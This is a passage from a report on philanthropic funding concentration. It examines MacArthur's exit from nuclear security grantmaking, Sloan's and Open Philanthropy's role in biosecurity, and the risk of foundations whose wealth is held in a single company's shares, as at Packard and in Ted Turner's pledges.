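Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, says that MacArthur estimated it supplied about 45% of philanthropic money for civil society groups working on nuclear issues, most of them American. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) puts MacArthur's share lower, at 32%. It uses the database of the Peace and Security Funders Group, a donor network that Alexandra Toma ran, and finds that private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear work between 2014 and 2020, of which MacArthur gave about $15 million. MacArthur's own total for October 2014 to June 2020 is $100.8 million, which comes to $17.5 million a year, or 37% of Toma's annual total.

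Even with MacArthur's share at 45%, the field's concentration index would have been between about 0.20 and 0.42. The upper figure assumes a second donor as large as MacArthur. Both are below the 0.51 calculated for AI safety in 2025. But Toma's map of the grants showed a cluster of organisations with few major funders besides MacArthur, and a field-wide average does not describe them well.

### A bet with a deadline

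As president, Julia Stasch set up a few large programmes called "Big Bets", each with a limited time to achieve a large change. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so the nuclear bet, which the trustees approved in December 2015, aimed to end production of both and eliminate existing stocks.

Under the plan, grantees would produce policy ideas, keep experts and officials from rival countries talking and train new people. This work would help to strengthen, by 2025, the treaties and norms that restrain nuclear weapons, so that governments could negotiate a worldwide agreement on the materials by 2030. Less than a year after the trustees approved the plan, Donald Trump won the presidency. In 2017 the trustees moved more of the money into defending existing agreements, but they kept the same goals and much the same methods.

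MacArthur hired ORS Impact, a Seattle evaluation firm, to follow the programme. The firm's *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) drew on interviews, surveys and grant reports gathered between May 2019 and June 2020, and found that the early steps were working. Grantees' proposals had reached senior congressional staff and had contributed to some decisions, including the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina and research into running American naval submarines on uranium unsuitable for weapons.

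The plan's later steps were not working. The United States had withdrawn from the nuclear deal with Iran and from a treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles, and talks on a treaty to stop production of weapons material had stalled. The evaluators judged the treaty system considerably weaker than in 2015 and saw no clear path to the 2025 goal unless politics improved and the MacArthur Foundation changed its strategy. They offered several possible reasons: a hostile political climate, data too poor to detect the grants' effects, or gaps in the plan's logic. None of these implies that work on nuclear risk had become useless. In its published summary, the foundation warned that the evaluators had not assessed the wider field and that applying their findings to it would misuse the report.

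### Why MacArthur left

The evaluators delivered their report in September 2020, and by the end of the year MacArthur had decided to leave. It began telling grantees early in 2021, and most other people learned of it from a Politico article in July.

MacArthur left the field because neither its investments nor the political climate offered a route to its goal, according to Valerie Chang, who led its nuclear team, in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. Its other Big Bet programmes also had closing dates: Nigeria in 2024, criminal justice in 2025 and climate in 2026. John Palfrey, who became president in 2019, argued in Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding* that a foundation which never ends programmes cannot change with the times or take on a more diverse set of grantees. He also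 expected MacArthur to keep some role in peace and security under a different strategy. This suggests that the foundation was applying a general rule and not singling out nuclear weapons.

That explanation is incomplete. MacArthur ended the nuclear programme earlier than it had originally planned, according to a footnote in the later evaluation of its final grants. Failing to reach a goal is also a reason to drop that goal, but not necessarily to stop funding the subject. In *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that MacArthur had long supported, found it puzzling that the board had not moved the money to nuclear work with better prospects. Its director, Daryl Kimball, pointed out that experts and governments had been trying to stop production of these materials since the 1960s, so nobody should have expected a breakthrough within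 five or ten years.

Rohlfing, who stresses that she cannot speak for MacArthur, points to changes in its leadership. The trustees' knowledge of nuclear weapons faded along with public interest after the Cold War. Palfrey arrived and reviewed the foundation's priorities, and Emma Belcher, who led the nuclear programme, left in 2020 to run Ploughshares. By the time the board decided, Rohlfing says, nobody senior was left to argue for the subject, and MacArthur moved towards climate and social justice. Krepon similarly thought that the new leadership had grown tired of nuclear weapons and preferred to work on homelessness. Mitchel Wallerstein, a former vice-president who had overseen MacArthur's international grants, agreed that the decision was shortsighted. These critics infer MacArthur's reasons mainly from the timing, and most of them had lost a funder. An opinion article in The Hill, *Why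 nuclear arms control is dead*, guessed that MacArthur had lost faith in cautious, step-by-step arms control, but offered no inside evidence.

MacArthur abandoned its goal for uranium and plutonium because of the evaluation, and it probably set no new nuclear goal because its people had changed. John D. MacArthur died six years before the programme began, so donor succession in the usual sense was not a cause. The programme started because one trustee cared about the subject, and it ended soon after its last senior advocate left. In 2020, Belcher's departure might have been a better warning to grantees than the evaluators' questions.

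Krepon also disputes judging this work by targets. He considers every year without a nuclear war a success for the people trying to prevent one. He is right that prevention leaves little to measure, but a donor who accepted his standard would never have a reason to leave, because any group could claim credit for a war that did not happen. Kimball's objection is more useful. MacArthur could have set intermediate goals that its grantees had some chance of reaching, such as preserving particular agreements, and judged the work on those.

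### The final grants

MacArthur spent about $30 million over three years to ease its exit. According to the programme officers Kalionzes and Schlater, it made its last awards in June 2022, sent the last payments at the end of 2023 and expected the projects to finish by mid-2024. Grantees therefore had nearly three years between the first warning and the last payment. The cuts began before the exit was complete, with annual funding falling from $15–20 million to about $10 million.

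MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) sets out four purposes for most of the money:

| Purpose of the final grants | Amount ($m) | Grantees | Average per grantee ($m) | Progress, in the evaluators' view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep core organisations going | 12.8 | 10 | 1.28 | Good |
| Bring new people and groups into the field | 5.5 | 13 | 0.42 | Mixed |
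| Develop alternatives to deterrence theory | 4.3 | 5 | 0.86 | Some |
| Reduce the weapons risks of expanding nuclear power | 3.1 | 5 | 0.62 | Some |

Only half of this money went to keeping core organisations alive. The other half started or expanded work that would need a new funder within two or three years. This was defensible, since a field that only preserves its existing institutions may struggle to attract new donors. But the evaluators noted that two years was too short for serious research on deterrence. The grantees had not finished their research when the money ended.

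The core organisations valued the flexible money highly, and all ten took steps to raise more. Nearly half of them found some replacement funding, though the evaluators counted any amount, however small. Most worried about keeping up their normal work. The evaluators held their last interviews in July 2024, as the final projects were closing, so their results show how well grantees prepared for the loss more than how they coped with it.

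Two Washington groups survived losing about a quarter of their income, with support from members, individual donors and several foundations. The Arms Control Association had received $400,000 a year in general support, 25% of its $1.6 million budget. Cutting staff in proportion would have meant losing about three of its 11.5 full-time posts. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lost a grant of $335,000 a year, 28% of its budget of about $1.2 million, according to its director, John Tierney (2021), in *'A big blow'*. It received another $300,000 for one year in 2021, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation*. Both groups appealed to their supporters for donations within days of the Politico article. By early 2024 Tierney described the Center as very stable, and both groups were still publishing in late 2026.

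### Who filled the gap

Toma estimated in June 2022 that the field would be short about $5 million a year after 2023, the difference between MacArthur's $15 million a year and the $10 million a year that Longview Philanthropy expected to give. Longview had just hired Carl Robichaud, who had run Carnegie's nuclear grants for more than a decade.

The $5 million shortfall was a forecast that depended on uncertain figures for both MacArthur's and Longview's giving. If MacArthur's actual giving was $17.5 million, the shortfall was $7.5 million. Longview's $10 million may have relied on the Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, which planned to give the field about that much each year until FTX collapsed in November 2022. Without Longview's money, the shortfall would have been at least $15 million, or about a third of the field's philanthropic income. Toma listed the size of Longview's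 giving among her main uncertainties, and she expected a brain drain that might be irreversible even if the shortfall stayed small.

No reliable data series shows how large the gap became. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, quotes yearly totals from the Peace and Security Funding Map, the funders' database, which fall from $83.7 million in 2018 to $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. Most of that drop came before MacArthur had announced anything, and late reporting probably accounts for part of it. *Nuclear weapons are an ever present danger*, a 2022 opinion article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, used the same database to put nuclear issues below 1% of the previous year's peace and security grants. Such grants totaled roughly $435 million in 2019, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York, so 1% would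 be about $4 million. MacArthur alone had awarded $21.3 million of its final grants by February 2022, so the database cannot have been complete.

The clearest new money came from a consortium that Carnegie formed with Longview, the adviser Founders Pledge and the foundation PAX sapiens. It committed $10.2 million in April 2025, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025), sixteen months after MacArthur's last payments. That is about two-thirds of what MacArthur gave in an average year, and some of it may have replaced grants that Carnegie and Longview would have made anyway. Carnegie later announced $8.2 million for 20 organisations, in grants of $300,000 to $800,000. Eight of these grants came through the consortium's call for proposals. The Global Challenges Foundation also joined the consortium, which opened another round in April 2026,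 according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026).

This money pays for particular studies and the people who write them, whereas MacArthur's general support paid for an office, a magazine and analysts who would still be there when an unexpected crisis came. The consortium asks applicants to show how a proposed project could plausibly lower nuclear risk. The Carnegie Corporation of New York lists awards such as $600,000 to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study whether inspectors could verify the Outer Space Treaty, and $275,000 for modelling nuclear escalation in orbit.

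The older funders could do less. Ploughshares under Belcher described itself as a "field builder", offering convening and flexible grants, but it raises its money from other donors and was running a year-end appeal in November 2026. The Skoll Foundation, which supports Ploughshares, said only that it had no plans to change its work. Some of the same people also moved between funders, Belcher from MacArthur to Ploughshares and Robichaud from Carnegie to Longview. These moves helped the field keep its contacts and memory, but they also mean that the new funders added fewer independent judgements than one would expect from their number.

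Meanwhile, the US government was reducing its own role in arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. In October, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) reported that the United States was restricting money for two international agencies that its own State Department credits with advancing national security. In December, *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (Arms Control Association, 2026) argued that the US government had lost trained staff, professional contacts and the capacity to prepare for negotiations.

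The need for that capacity may be returning. The leaders of the United States, Russia and China held their first three-way summit in November 2026, and the three governments planned to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Preparing for such talks requires people who know the old treaties, can explain how inspections work and have met their counterparts abroad. Foundations helped keep such people employed during earlier quiet periods. In 2025 Robichaud argued that the field needed to reinvest in this kind of expertise.

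### Whether the exit was a useful shock

The evaluators of the final grants found that the same people had led nuclear arms control for decades, that most established organisations worked separately, and that newcomers had trouble finding a place. Groups had done little to build public support for their policies. Some grantees told the evaluators that a "shaking up" might be what the field needed, while others feared fewer organisations and less innovation.

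Toma made the fullest argument for using MacArthur's exit to start again. She observed that funders sometimes keep a favourite organisation on "philanthropic life-support", giving it enough money to exist but too little to succeed, because they're attached to its staff or to their own record. A big exit forces the remaining donors to decide which groups deserve saving. Toma had closed an organisation herself and thought others should consider merging or winding down. Two campaign groups, Global Zero and Beyond the Bomb, were about to merge when she wrote, though she did not attribute this to MacArthur's decision. Others hoped new money would shift the field towards war between the great powers and away from the spread of weapons to new countries, which had been MacArthur's main focus.

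The consortium's awards fund work on space, crisis communication between rivals and what to do if deterrence fails, and Carnegie's wider round of grants also covers artificial intelligence. These subjects suit a period in which China, Russia and the United States compete more openly. The field might have been slower to take them up if it were still organised around its former largest funder's focus on uranium and plutonium.

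But a loss of funding favours organisations with reserves, membership lists and well-known directors, which are mostly the older ones, whether or not their ideas are good. Several grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because money was scarce and working conditions were poor. MacArthur had spent $5.5 million of its final grants on bringing in new people, and its exit pushed some of the newcomers out. Toma herself warned that rebuilding a field from nothing costs far more than assessing and improving the existing one.

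The argument that MacArthur's exit was a useful shock would be much stronger if new donors had been ready with general support when the foundation's payments stopped. The consortium's first money came more than a year later and was mostly for projects. Established think tanks could wait that long, but young analysts on fixed-term contracts usually could not.

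## Biosecurity: one donor leaves, another takes over

Policy groups in biosecurity waited about six years for a new major donor, compared with more than a year for nuclear arms control after MacArthur's last payments. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation ended its biosecurity programme in 2010. No other foundation seems to have replaced it on a similar scale until January 2017, when Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made its first large grant to the field's leading think tank. In between, the field relied mostly on the US government, which had plenty of money for biological threats but only for some kinds of work.

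### What Sloan paid for

Sloan started the programme in 2000, the year before the 11 September attacks and the anthrax letters that killed five people. Sloan says the US government was not organised to deal with biosecurity at the time. Sloan spent $44.1 million over the decade. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013), Olsiewski, the programme's director, said that Sloan studied the field, chose a few people and organisations, and invited them to apply.

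One of its main grantees was a think tank now called the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. It began at Johns Hopkins University in 1998 under D. A. Henderson, who had led the worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox. In 2003 Henderson, Thomas Inglesby, Tara O'Toole and about 20 staff left for the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), a large hospital group that had made them a lucrative offer, according to Russo's *Biodefense pioneers to start new Pittsburgh center*. In 2005 the Center ran Atlantic Storm, an exercise in which former senior officials played heads of state facing a smallpox attack.

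Sloan also paid for work that governments and companies could adopt. The genetic sequences of viruses such as smallpox are public, so a buyer could try to order the DNA by post. Sloan funded work on preventing this, which Olsiewski says is part of the reason the government issued guidance for companies that sell DNA. The foundation also sponsored the Fink report, in which a committee of the National Academies identified the kinds of experiment that might be dangerous enough to need review. It funded Interpol's training of police forces, better air filtration for large buildings, and the development of Ready.gov, the government's website on preparing for emergencies.

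The main evaluation of the programme is *Preparing for Bioterrorism*, a book by Gigi Kwik Gronvall, who knew the programme well but worked at the Center, one of its chief beneficiaries. The accounting firm PwC also wrote a report on the programme. Sloan itself goes further, claiming that the programme drew so much attention to biological threats that federal biodefence funding rose by more than 2,000% between 2000 and 2010.

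The timing suggests that the anthrax letters had much more to do with this than the grants did. According to a government report cited in a history published by ABC-CLIO, federal bioterrorism funding grew twentyfold between 1999 and 2004. If both figures are roughly right, nearly all the growth came in the first half of Sloan's programme, just after the attacks. Sloan probably contributed by having experts, proposals and a functioning think tank ready when officials suddenly wanted them.

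### Why Sloan stopped

Olsiewski told GiveWell that Sloan funds most of its subjects in ten-year cycles. The biosecurity programme therefore ended roughly when it normally would have. The arrival of government money made the decision easier to defend but probably did not determine its timing. MacArthur, by contrast, left nuclear work earlier than it had planned, after an unfavourable evaluation.

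The mood at the end was optimistic. In October 2011 the Center and Sloan held a conference to review the ten years since the anthrax letters. CNAS's *Experts Optimistic at U.S. Biosecurity Outlook* (2011) reports that Inglesby, by then the Center's director, gave three reasons for optimism, the first being the community of experts in the room. Olsiewski said in 2013 that many of Sloan's grantees were still working on biosecurity.

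By 2013 the Carnegie Corporation and MacArthur, like Sloan, had stopped funding biosecurity. In 2009 the Carnegie Corporation of New York (2009) was still promoting security training for life scientists. The Ford Foundation (2009) gave the University of Maryland $155,000 to design an oversight system for dangerous pathogens, a grant that ended in September 2010. Several foundations left within a few years of one another, and each could reasonably have thought that the federal government was dealing with the problem.

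### What government money would buy

After the anthrax letters, the federal government gave state and local health departments more money to prepare for another attack (Gursky, *Progress and Peril*). It also created Project BioShield to develop drugs and vaccines, BioWatch to sample the air in cities, a biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and an advisory board on research that could be misused. Some scientists disliked the sudden shift. Miller's *Bioterrorism Research* quotes the Stanford microbiologist Stanley Falkow as "very upset by the focus on bioterrorism", and more than 750 scientists later signed an open letter of protest to the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research.

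Policy groups could get some of this money, mostly for specified projects. The UPMC Center for Health Security's *Annual Report 2015-2016* (2016) lists 15 funders and partners, seven of them parts of the US government. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention paid for advice to Togo and Benin on safely storing dangerous pathogens. A Pentagon agency supported regular meetings between experts and officials from the United States and Southeast Asia. The Center also advised the Food and Drug Administration, another of its funders, on how to explain emergency drugs and vaccines to the public. These projects were useful and met the agencies' needs, but the agencies had less reason to pay for criticism of their own policies or for a study that nobody had requested.

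The Center's freedom to choose its work came mainly from its host, UPMC. The Center for Biosecurity of UPMC's *Annual Report 2010-2011* (2011) credits UPMC with allowing the Center to be independent and to take on unexpected problems, and Inglesby thanked both Sloan and UPMC's chief executive, Jeffrey Romoff. UPMC was still giving unrestricted money in 2016, and Sloan was still listed as a funder, though the Center did not state how much Sloan gave. UPMC, a hospital group, therefore did much to support the field's best-known think tank as it moved from one foundation's funding to another's, while other policy groups had no such host.

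Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) gives the clearest account of how this period harmed the Center. The Center's senior staff spent much of their time raising money and managing contracts. Open Philanthropy thought the Center had strongly influenced policy around 2001 but saw less evidence of influence in recent years, which it attributed to tight funding, reliance on government contracts and less interest in the subject among officials.

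Open Philanthropy wrote this to justify a grant, and the Center's staff reviewed the text, so neither had much reason to play down the problem. One detail also counts against the account, since the Pentagon agency had paid for a study of international laboratory safety standards that Open Philanthropy named among the Center's most valuable past work. Government contracts could evidently support good work on catastrophic accidents, but they gave the Center little room to do it unless an official wanted it.

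### The second donor

Alexander Berger, now the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, was one of the two researchers who interviewed Olsiewski for GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. The new donor therefore learned about the field partly from the old one, three years after Sloan's programme ended. Open Philanthropy began work on biosecurity in about 2015.

Open Philanthropy's first large grant to the Center was $16 million over three years, mostly unrestricted. Open Philanthropy expected to raise the Center's annual budget from $5.3 million to about $8 million. It planned for about $1.5 million a year to free staff from projects they thought less important, $1 million to $1.3 million to go to new staff, $1.2 million to $1.5 million to cover project costs, and $1.3 million to replace part of the money the Center lost when it left UPMC for Johns Hopkins. The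 Center was to spend about a third of its money and staff time on the worst possible pandemics, which Open Philanthropy cared about more than the Center did.

The grant came to $5.3 million a year, two-thirds of the new budget, so the Center's concentration index was between 0.44 and 0.56. The Center now relied less on the government, but it depended on a single foundation. The change was probably still worthwhile, because seven agencies under the same Congress and president are less diverse than they look, and the foundation's money was flexible.

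Open Philanthropy renewed its support twice and funded other policy groups:

| Grantee | Total ($m) | Term | Per year ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Health Security, 2017 | 16.0 | 3 years | 5.3 |
| Center for Health Security, 2019 | 20.2 | 3 years | 6.7 |
| Center for Health Security, 2023 | 10.0 | 3 years | 3.3 |
| Council on Strategic Risks | 6.5 | 3 years | 2.2 |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, two grants | 4.6 | 2 years | 2.3 |

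The three grants to the Center total $46.2 million, slightly more than Sloan spent on the whole field in ten years, before adjusting for inflation. Open Philanthropy (2019) also intended its second grant to support a programme for future leaders in biosecurity. Its 2023 grant halved the yearly amount. Open Philanthropy was still funding the Center, but if the Center had planned on the 2019 yearly amount, it would have had to find another $3.4 million a year. The other amounts come from Open Philanthropy's records for the Council, a Washington security institute, and the Commission, a panel of former officials that proposes biodefence policy.

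### Who else pays

The fund has made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*. Its share of biosecurity philanthropy depends on how broadly the field is defined. If the field includes vaccine development and research into how germs cause disease, foundations probably give around $1 billion a year. Wellcome, a British charitable foundation, and the Gates Foundation may each supply about 30% of that, and Coefficient Giving only a few per cent.

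Neither of the two largest donors concentrates on engineered pathogens, screening of DNA orders or policy for extreme pandemics. Coefficient Giving is very likely the largest private donor in these areas, but estimates are too rough to give its share. This narrow definition of the field is the right one for a think tank worried about losing its grant, because a foundation that funds vaccine trials may have no programme the think tank could apply to.

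Two recent grants to the Pandemic Center at Brown University are examples of the other funding available. Brown Pandemic Center's *Global Charitable Foundation Wellcome Awards Grant to Pandemic Center for Groundbreaking Work* (2026) announces a Wellcome grant for monitoring climate-sensitive infectious diseases. Carnegie has returned to biosecurity with $900,000 over three years to train African policymakers in reducing biological threats, according to Brown Pandemic Center's *Strengthening Biological Threat Reduction in Africa* (2026). That is $300,000 a year, less than a tenth of what Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant gave the Center for Health Security.

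Founders Pledge also gives a little through its catastrophic risks fund. Its *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks* argues that most government health security spending does not target the most extreme pandemics, and recommends SecureBio and IBBIS, two organisations working on biological threats. Founders Pledge was asking for donations to its own fund at the time, but its description of government spending fits what agencies bought from the Center. As in nuclear arms control, the funders have people as well as subjects in common. Christian Ruhl, who wrote the announcement, now works on Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team.

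### Leaving while government spends, and leaving while it cuts

Sloan left at a good time. Federal spending was many times what it had been in 2000, the Center had a host that gave it general support, and Sloan usually ran programmes for ten years, so grantees could have seen the end coming. Leaving also let Sloan take up research on microbes inside buildings and on synthetic biology, including its possible misuse. On the surface, this was the handover to the state that Rob Reich recommends.

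Federal interest was already fading, which weakened Sloan's position. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Congress was moving to cut BioShield in 2010 and the Obama administration went along. The cut was defensible, since critics thought the project had produced little of value. But Olsiewski gave a more general explanation in 2013, saying that people press politicians to act after an attack and that the pressure disappears when several years pass without another. By then automatic budget cuts had forced some staff at a Pentagon research agency to take unpaid leave.

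Covid-19 produced a similar decline in interest. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation research institute, said that policymakers were "sick and tired of hearing about the pandemic" in *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, published by Founders Pledge in 2023. Inglesby reported the same fatigue in government, and it also affected traditional foundations. Some donors left then, and the collapse of FTX removed millions more in funding.

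In March 2025 the Trump administration extended the cuts to research, cancelling funding for dozens of studies of vaccines and treatments on the ground that the Covid pandemic was over. Zimmer and Mandavilli (2025) reported that nine of the cancelled awards had paid for centres developing antiviral drugs against pathogens that could cause new pandemics. NIH had 7,400 fewer grants in fiscal year 2026 than the year before, according to *NIH sees 7,400 fewer grants during fiscal year 2026* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. That number probably overstates the loss of funding, because NIH put $1.9 billion into awards that cover several years at once.

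An agreement between agencies would transfer NIH research funds to military biodefence programmes, and members of Congress have objected, as CIDRAP's *Lawmakers criticize deal that would send NIH funds to Department of Defense* reports. Total federal biodefence funding could therefore stay level while civilian researchers lose their grants. Johns Hopkins, the Center's host, laid off about 110 people in June 2026 and blamed federal cuts (Weaver, 2026, *Johns Hopkins University lays off 110 workers after losing some federal funding*). These university-wide layoffs make it less likely that Johns Hopkins could step in to support the Center, as UPMC once did.

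If Coefficient Giving left biosecurity now, its grantees would be seeking money at the same time as researchers who have lost federal grants. Good Ventures is already helping to make up for government cuts in global health. International aid fell by more than 20% in 2025, and Coefficient Giving (2026) launched a $165 million fund, backed by Good Ventures and two other donors, to help poorer countries decide which health programmes to keep. If Good Ventures changed its priorities, both fields could therefore lose funding while governments were also cutting theirs.

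Donors deciding when to leave a field can check who would pay for each part of the work. Federal money could take over vaccine development and still leave independent policy groups short of funds. Government is unlikely to fund its own critics over the long term, even when budgets are growing, so a rise in biodefence spending is not a good reason for a donor to drop these groups.

The other is to keep giving a small amount of general support after the main programme ends. Open Philanthropy thought $1.5 million a year was enough to free the Center's staff from less important contracts. Paying that from 2011 to 2016 would have cost Sloan $9 million, about a fifth of what it had already spent. The money might have bought more influence on policy at a time when the Center had little, though Sloan would have had to give up some of its new work on buildings and synthetic biology.

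Three-year final grants are generous by most foundations' standards, but they may run out before a boom in public spending ends. Congress moved against BioShield about nine years after the anthrax letters, and NIH cancelled its pandemic grants five years after Covid-19 began. If a donor had left in 2021, when governments were spending heavily on the pandemic, its three-year final grants would have run out in 2024, the year before NIH's cancellations.

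## When the fortune behind the grants shrinks or is taken back

MacArthur and Sloan chose to leave their fields and had the money to do so gradually. Other donors still want to give, but their fortune shrinks or a court lets someone else claim it. These donors already agree that the work is important, so arguing for it doesn't help, and they may not have the money for final grants. Grantees can at least approach other funders without having to explain why the last one lost interest, but those funders may also be cutting back if they hold similar investments.

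### Fortunes held in one company's shares

Most donors rich enough to sustain a research field founded a company or joined one early, and much of their wealth is still in its shares. Much of the money now promised to AI safety, for example, depends on Anthropic and OpenAI shares. A foundation's endowment also depends on the share price if the founder gives it shares and the trustees keep them. When the price falls, the foundation's assets shrink, and it usually cuts its grants within a year or two. The fraction of its income that a field loses is the donor's share of its funding multiplied by the fraction the donor cuts from its grants. If a donor supplies half of a field's money and cuts its grants by two-thirds, the field loses a third of its income.

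Single shares are much riskier than the stock market's long record suggests. Hendrik Bessembinder's *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018) compared every common stock on the main US exchanges from 1926 to 2016 with Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government that carry almost no risk. Only 42.6% of the stocks beat Treasury bills over their time on the market, even with dividends reinvested, and the most common return, rounded to the nearest 5%, was a total loss. The market as a whole did far better than Treasury bills because a few companies made very large gains. His update, *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (2026), covers 29,754 stocks up to 2025. The median stock lost 6.9% over its lifetime, and 46 companies produced half of the $91 trillion that shareholders gained beyond what Treasury bills would have paid.

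Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Bessembinder imagines a share that rises or falls by 20% in each period, with equal probability. After two periods, the holder has a one-in-four chance each of a 44% gain and a 36% loss. Otherwise the share rises once and falls once, which leaves a 4% loss, because 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96. The average return is zero, but the holder loses money three times out of four. Over longer periods, the average depends more and more on rare, very large gains.

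Bessembinder's sample includes thousands of tiny companies, whereas a company that has made its founder a major philanthropist has already succeeded. *Underperformance of Concentrated Stock Positions* (Petajisto, 2023) excludes the smallest companies and examines stocks whose returns over the previous five years were in the top fifth. Over the next ten years, their median return was 17.8% below the market's. Morgan Stanley's investment arm, which has an interest in persuading rich people to diversify, paid for the study, but the result is consistent with Bessembinder's.

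A field could cope with a shortfall of 17.8% over ten years, but a sudden collapse is a greater danger. Petajisto puts the market's volatility at about 15% a year and the additional volatility of a single share at roughly 20% to 40%. If the additional volatility is 30% and the share otherwise moves with the market, the share's total volatility is √(15² + 30²), or about 34%, more than twice the market's.

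Founders have reasons to keep their fortunes in one company's shares, since selling means paying tax and giving up control. Charitable endowments pay little or no tax when they sell and rarely need control, but some still keep such holdings. In 2000 Emory University had more than half of its roughly $5 billion endowment in Coca-Cola shares, which had come from a donor. Petajisto thinks loyalty to the donors and faith in past performance probably explain this. The university defended its position by saying it was still ahead of a diversified portfolio over the previous 15 years. That is a fair argument for a donor who cares only about the total given over a lifetime, because a rare huge gain can make up for many losses, but it is less useful to a research group that has to pay salaries every month.

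### Packard after the technology crash

Before his death in 1996, David Packard, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard (HP), wrote to his foundation's trustees encouraging them to keep the company's stock. They kept it out of respect for his wishes, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cutting Its Losses* (2003). In 1998 his estate gave the David and Lucile Packard Foundation another $6.2 billion in HP shares. Apart from some property, the foundation's only other investment was in Agilent, a company spun off from HP. The stock then fell 74%, according to The Daily Record's *Foundations tend to hold tightly to equities, and lose billions in slump* (2003).

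| Packard Foundation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $13.1bn (1999) | $4.8bn (end of 2002) |
| Grants awarded | $615m (2000) | $200m (2003 budget) |
| Number of grants | 1,510 (2001) | 874 (2002) |
| Staff | 160 | 100 |

The 2000 figure for grants comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Nonprofits Yet Another Victim of Dow Rout as Grants Drop Off*, and the rest from The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Assets fell by 63% and grants by 67%. Other foundations lost much less in the crash. The median large foundation lost 10% of its assets in 2001, according to the Chronicle's *Foundation Assets Sag* (2002), and 9% in 2002, according to its *No More Wiggle Room* (2003).

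The crash took Packard's giving back to roughly its 1997 level. The Chronicle of Philanthropy had reported that the foundation planned to give $450 million in 1999, up 124% in two years, which implies about $200 million in 1997. The groups in most danger were therefore those that had started or expanded during the boom. Packard had spent more than $20 million on science teaching at 30 tribal colleges, a subject few other donors were interested in. Its programme to help charities run better had awarded $43.8 million in 2000, and the trustees kept just $3 million of that kind of work.

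The trustees protected what the founders had cared about most. A children's hospital at Stanford kept its seven-year grant of $230 million, and a marine research institute that David Packard had founded was to receive $32 million in 2003. A consultant who had worked with the foundation complained that it had stood by the family's commitments and cut strategic work disproportionately. The population programme survived, but it stopped paying for reproductive health services in Mexico, Myanmar and Sudan. A shrinking foundation is unlikely to cut all its grants equally, so people in a field that depends on one should consider how close their work is to the founder's own interests.

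Packard eased the cuts by honouring every multi-year grant it had already made and setting aside at least $20 million for groups that were losing their funding. Its 2003 payments were due to reach about $400 million, which was 8.6% of its assets and twice its budget for new grants. Grantees also had time to prepare, because HP's share price was public. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that one Washington research group, which got 8% of its $7.9 million budget from Packard, had cut its 2002 spending by several hundred thousand dollars in anticipation.

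In summer 2002, after most of the losses, the Packard Foundation's trustees decided to sell half of its HP and Agilent shares by the end of 2007. Its later accounts (David and Lucile Packard Foundation, 2021) show total assets of about $9.1 billion. The foundation recovered, but too late to help a college laboratory that lost its grant in 2003.

### Turner's pledge in shares

On 8 January 2001 Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, and the former senator Sam Nunn launched the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) with a promise of $250 million over five years, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Launched* (2001). Turner had pledged stock in AOL Time Warner, the media company that had absorbed his own. AccessWDUN's *Billionaire Warren Buffett gives money, advice to Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2002) reported that by October 2002 the shares had lost nearly 80% of their value and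 NTI was short of cash. NTI had spent about $37 million in 21 months, or about $21 million a year, less than half of the promised $50 million a year.

At that price the original stock would have been worth little more than $50 million. Turner eventually paid about $74 million, or 30% of the pledge, according to *The Long View* (Preston, 2008). NTI then looked for other donors. Buffett pledged $2.5 million and NTI announced $1 million from the businessman J. B. Fuqua, which together covered 2% of the $176 million shortfall. Nunn hoped that Buffett's name would attract others, and the financier Peter Peterson later contributed. NTI survived on much less money than its founders had planned.

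In 1997 Turner had pledged $1 billion to the United Nations over ten years, and by 2002 he had paid half. The board in charge of the gift then agreed to spread the other $500 million over ten more years instead of five, AccessWDUN (2002) reported. By mid-2008 he had paid $692 million and still intended to pay the rest. NTI's pledge lost value as the share price fell because it was made in shares, while the UN's was in dollars and so was paid late instead. Turner may also have put the older promise first. Either way, a grantee that plans its budget around a pledge needs to know whether the donor has promised a number of shares or a sum of money, and what happens to the schedule if the price falls.

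Turner's third big charity, the Turner Foundation, supported environmental groups and had no endowment, so it depended on what he could transfer each year. In 2003 it laid off half its staff and made no grants for a year. A foundation with an endowment can keep making grants after the endowment shrinks, as Packard did, but one funded by yearly gifts from its founder has much less money in reserve.

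### The Future Fund

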